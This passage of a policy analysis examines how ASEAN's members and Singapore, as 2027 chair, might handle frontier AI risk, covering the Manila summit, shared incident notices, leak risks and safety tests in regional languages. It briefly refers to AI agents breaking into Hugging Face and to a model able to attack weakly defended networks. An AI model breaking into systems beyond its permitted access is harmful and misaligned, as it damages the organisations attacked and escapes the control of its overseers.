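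| Does it give a body the means to check developers' claims? | No | A planned secretariat, with no known access to models |

A signed agreement with one developer and a handful of testers would be enough to change the last answer to "partly", without a new declaration. The fourth answer is much less likely to change, because a threshold requires somebody with the authority to act when a model reaches it, and the members have given AI Safe no authority over anyone.

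### The Manila summit

ASEAN's leaders met in Manila from 15 to 17 November 2026, four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On the first day, they adopted a declaration on AI for small businesses. According to Asianet Newsable's *ASEAN Leaders Back New AI Declaration to Boost MSME Digital Growth*, the leaders want small firms to have affordable AI tools and cloud services, reliable internet, and training in how to use AI critically. On governance, they encourage voluntary frameworks and international standards on matters such as transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity.

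This is a reasonable economic policy, but it makes frontier risk more relevant to small firms. Their networks are probably the weakly defended kind that AISI found Mythos Preview could attack. A furniture maker in Cebu that moves its orders and payments online with a subsidised AI tool will have more to lose in such an attack. The leaders did ask for firms to identify and manage cybersecurity risks. Governments could make that easier by subsidising only tools that install security updates automatically.

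The day before the summit opened, ministers signed the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which should enter into force in early 2027, according to Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit kicks off in Philippines* (2026). The members were still negotiating it in Hanoi ten months earlier. The agreement is evidence that all eleven can agree on joint digital rules when they want to. But it also promises each of them more trade, while the benefit of preparing for a catastrophe can't be seen if the preparation works.

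Japan's announcement on the last day was closer to frontier risk. Its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that Japan and ASEAN had launched a partnership to address threats from AI in the region, according to HeadTopics' *ASEAN adopts online scam principles, DEFA signed*. The emphasis had shifted since January, when the two sides' digital ministers adopted a joint statement in Hanoi that was mostly about building AI. It covered joint development, data centres and training, as well as legal measures against misuse such as disinformation, according to The Nation's *Japan backs ASEAN’s needs-driven AI development initiative*.

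Whether the new partnership will deal with dangerous capabilities depends on its terms, since "threats" could mean anything from deepfakes to biological weapons. Japan would be a useful partner for the harder subjects because it has its own AI safety institute. It has also agreed to work with Cambodia on a Khmer large language model, and people who can build and check a Khmer model could also write safety tests in the language. Japan cannot offer early access to American models, because the developers decide who gets it.

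Other governments used the summit to promote their own approaches. Thailand proposed an ASEAN AI strategy that would avoid choosing between the great powers, and China and ASEAN named 2027 their year of AI cooperation. Malaysia called for more work with China on governance and regulatory safeguards, according to The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026). Chinese companies publish some of the leading open-weight models, so cooperation with China could cover models that agreements with OpenAI or Anthropic would not.

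Donald Trump attended a special ASEAN-US summit and talked about the economic growth that "super intelligence" could bring and about America's lead in developing it. The two sides also adopted principles for fighting online scams.

News reports on the summit described only a few of the more than 100 outcomes the Philippines counted (Sarabia, 2026, *Marcos hails Philippines’ ASEAN chairship, highlights over 100 outcomes*), so the leaders may have discussed the July breaches or included frontier risk in a longer text. The coverage does show that the AI measures they chose to promote were mainly about adoption, trade and scams.

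### What eleven states could gain together

Singapore could not get priority access to Anthropic's new models on its own. Some people argue that ASEAN would do better as a group. *From Soft Law to Hard Rules* (Modern Diplomacy, 2026) argues for a binding regional regulation that would give members "collective leverage" to prevent misuse and reduce gaps between national rules.

ASEAN's eleven members are a more important market together than any one of them is alone, but they can use that to pressure a developer only if they can believably threaten to keep its models out. Their leaders have just promised small businesses better access to AI, which makes such a threat less believable. The digital ministers also prefer optional measures. In Hanoi, they noted with approval AI recommendations that each government could adapt to its own priorities.

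Like Singapore, the members would therefore probably do better to offer developers something. In return, they could get early access to models, notice of incidents, or influence over standards, which are very different benefits.

Early access is the hardest to obtain because a developer would have to trust eleven governments, some with close ties to China, with details of an unreleased model. The US government, which already restricts chip exports to the region over fears about China, would probably object too. A more realistic arrangement would be for one member to test a model and share its conclusions with the others. Singapore is the natural choice because it already has agreements and a safety institute. The other members would then depend on Singapore's judgement instead of depending entirely on the developer's, as they do now.

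Incident notices are much more achievable. Developers must already send them to the EU's AI Office, and Anthropic has promised them to Singapore. If ASEAN agreed on one form and one address, a developer could send a single notice instead of eleven. This would also help Laos and Timor-Leste, which would struggle to negotiate their own agreements. The Regional CERT's platform could carry the notices, although its members would need to accept reports of strange behaviour by AI agents as well as ordinary attacks.

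The difficulty is confidentiality, because attackers could also use a notice about an unrepaired flaw. If each of the eleven governments independently had a 2% chance of leaking the notice before the developer finished the repair, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98^11, or about 20%. A developer might reasonably refuse to take that risk. ASEAN could lower it by sending the technical details only to the affected countries at first, and giving the others a general warning, then the details after the repair.

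The members could also gain some influence over standards. In the Hanoi declaration, the ministers said they wanted a stronger "collective voice in global AI governance". The members currently have no common position on frontier models, and Singapore was the only one among the first signatories of the September statement.

ASEAN decides by consensus, so a joint position would probably be weaker than Singapore's. It could still be useful where members have knowledge that others lack, as they do of the region's languages. They could ask for any international standard on safety testing to cover those languages, and offer to supply the test questions and people to judge the answers. No member would lose anything, and developers would get reusable tests. ASEAN already has a work plan with the EU that includes AI governance and digital standards, and has agreed with South Korea to seek more cooperation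 on AI safety. It could raise the idea with both without creating a new forum.

A shared position on capability thresholds would be harder to reach. A government that hosts data centres might fear losing customers, one negotiating a trade agreement with Washington might fear a dispute, and one with few specialists might not want to commit to a threshold it cannot measure. Getting all eleven members to agree could take a long time. Those that are ready could instead join Wong's proposed pilot on incident reporting and show the others how it works.

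### Singapore's year as chair

Singapore took over the ASEAN chairmanship for 2027 when the Manila summit closed. Its theme is "deeper integration, wider partnerships", and Wong spoke of moving towards a single market in which companies can operate more easily across borders, according to Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit concludes in Philippines* (2026).

Singapore's government had announced its plans for AI in June. According to *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (Baharudin, 2026), it would continue the Philippines' efforts to get small businesses to use AI, and it wanted shared AI tools for the region's firms and easier use of data across borders. Like the Manila declaration, these plans are about economic growth.

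Singapore has been much more outspoken about frontier risk outside ASEAN. In September, its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called for common rules, testing standards and possibly a new international institution (CNA, *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, 2026). The same week, Tan Kiat How said that countries with different approaches to regulation could still find common ground on evaluation and incident reporting (Lee, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, 2026).

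Timing may explain some of the difference, since Singapore set out its plans for the chairmanship a month before the July breaches became public. Its role as chair may explain more. At the United Nations, Singapore could speak for itself and choose which countries to work with, but an ASEAN chair has to find subjects that all eleven members will accept, and help for small businesses is easy to agree on.

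Singapore has more control over this agenda than a chair normally has, because its IMDA also leads the working group. That group can write frameworks, commission research and propose work for AI Safe without waiting for a summit. The group already organises events with Microsoft and Google, so it can raise incident notices with them before asking ministers to agree on anything.

The digital ministers next meet in January 2027 in Bandar Seri Begawan, Brunei, a year after they committed to getting AI Safe running. They could publish its budget and work plan there, and decide whether the working group should review page 17 in light of what happened in 2026.
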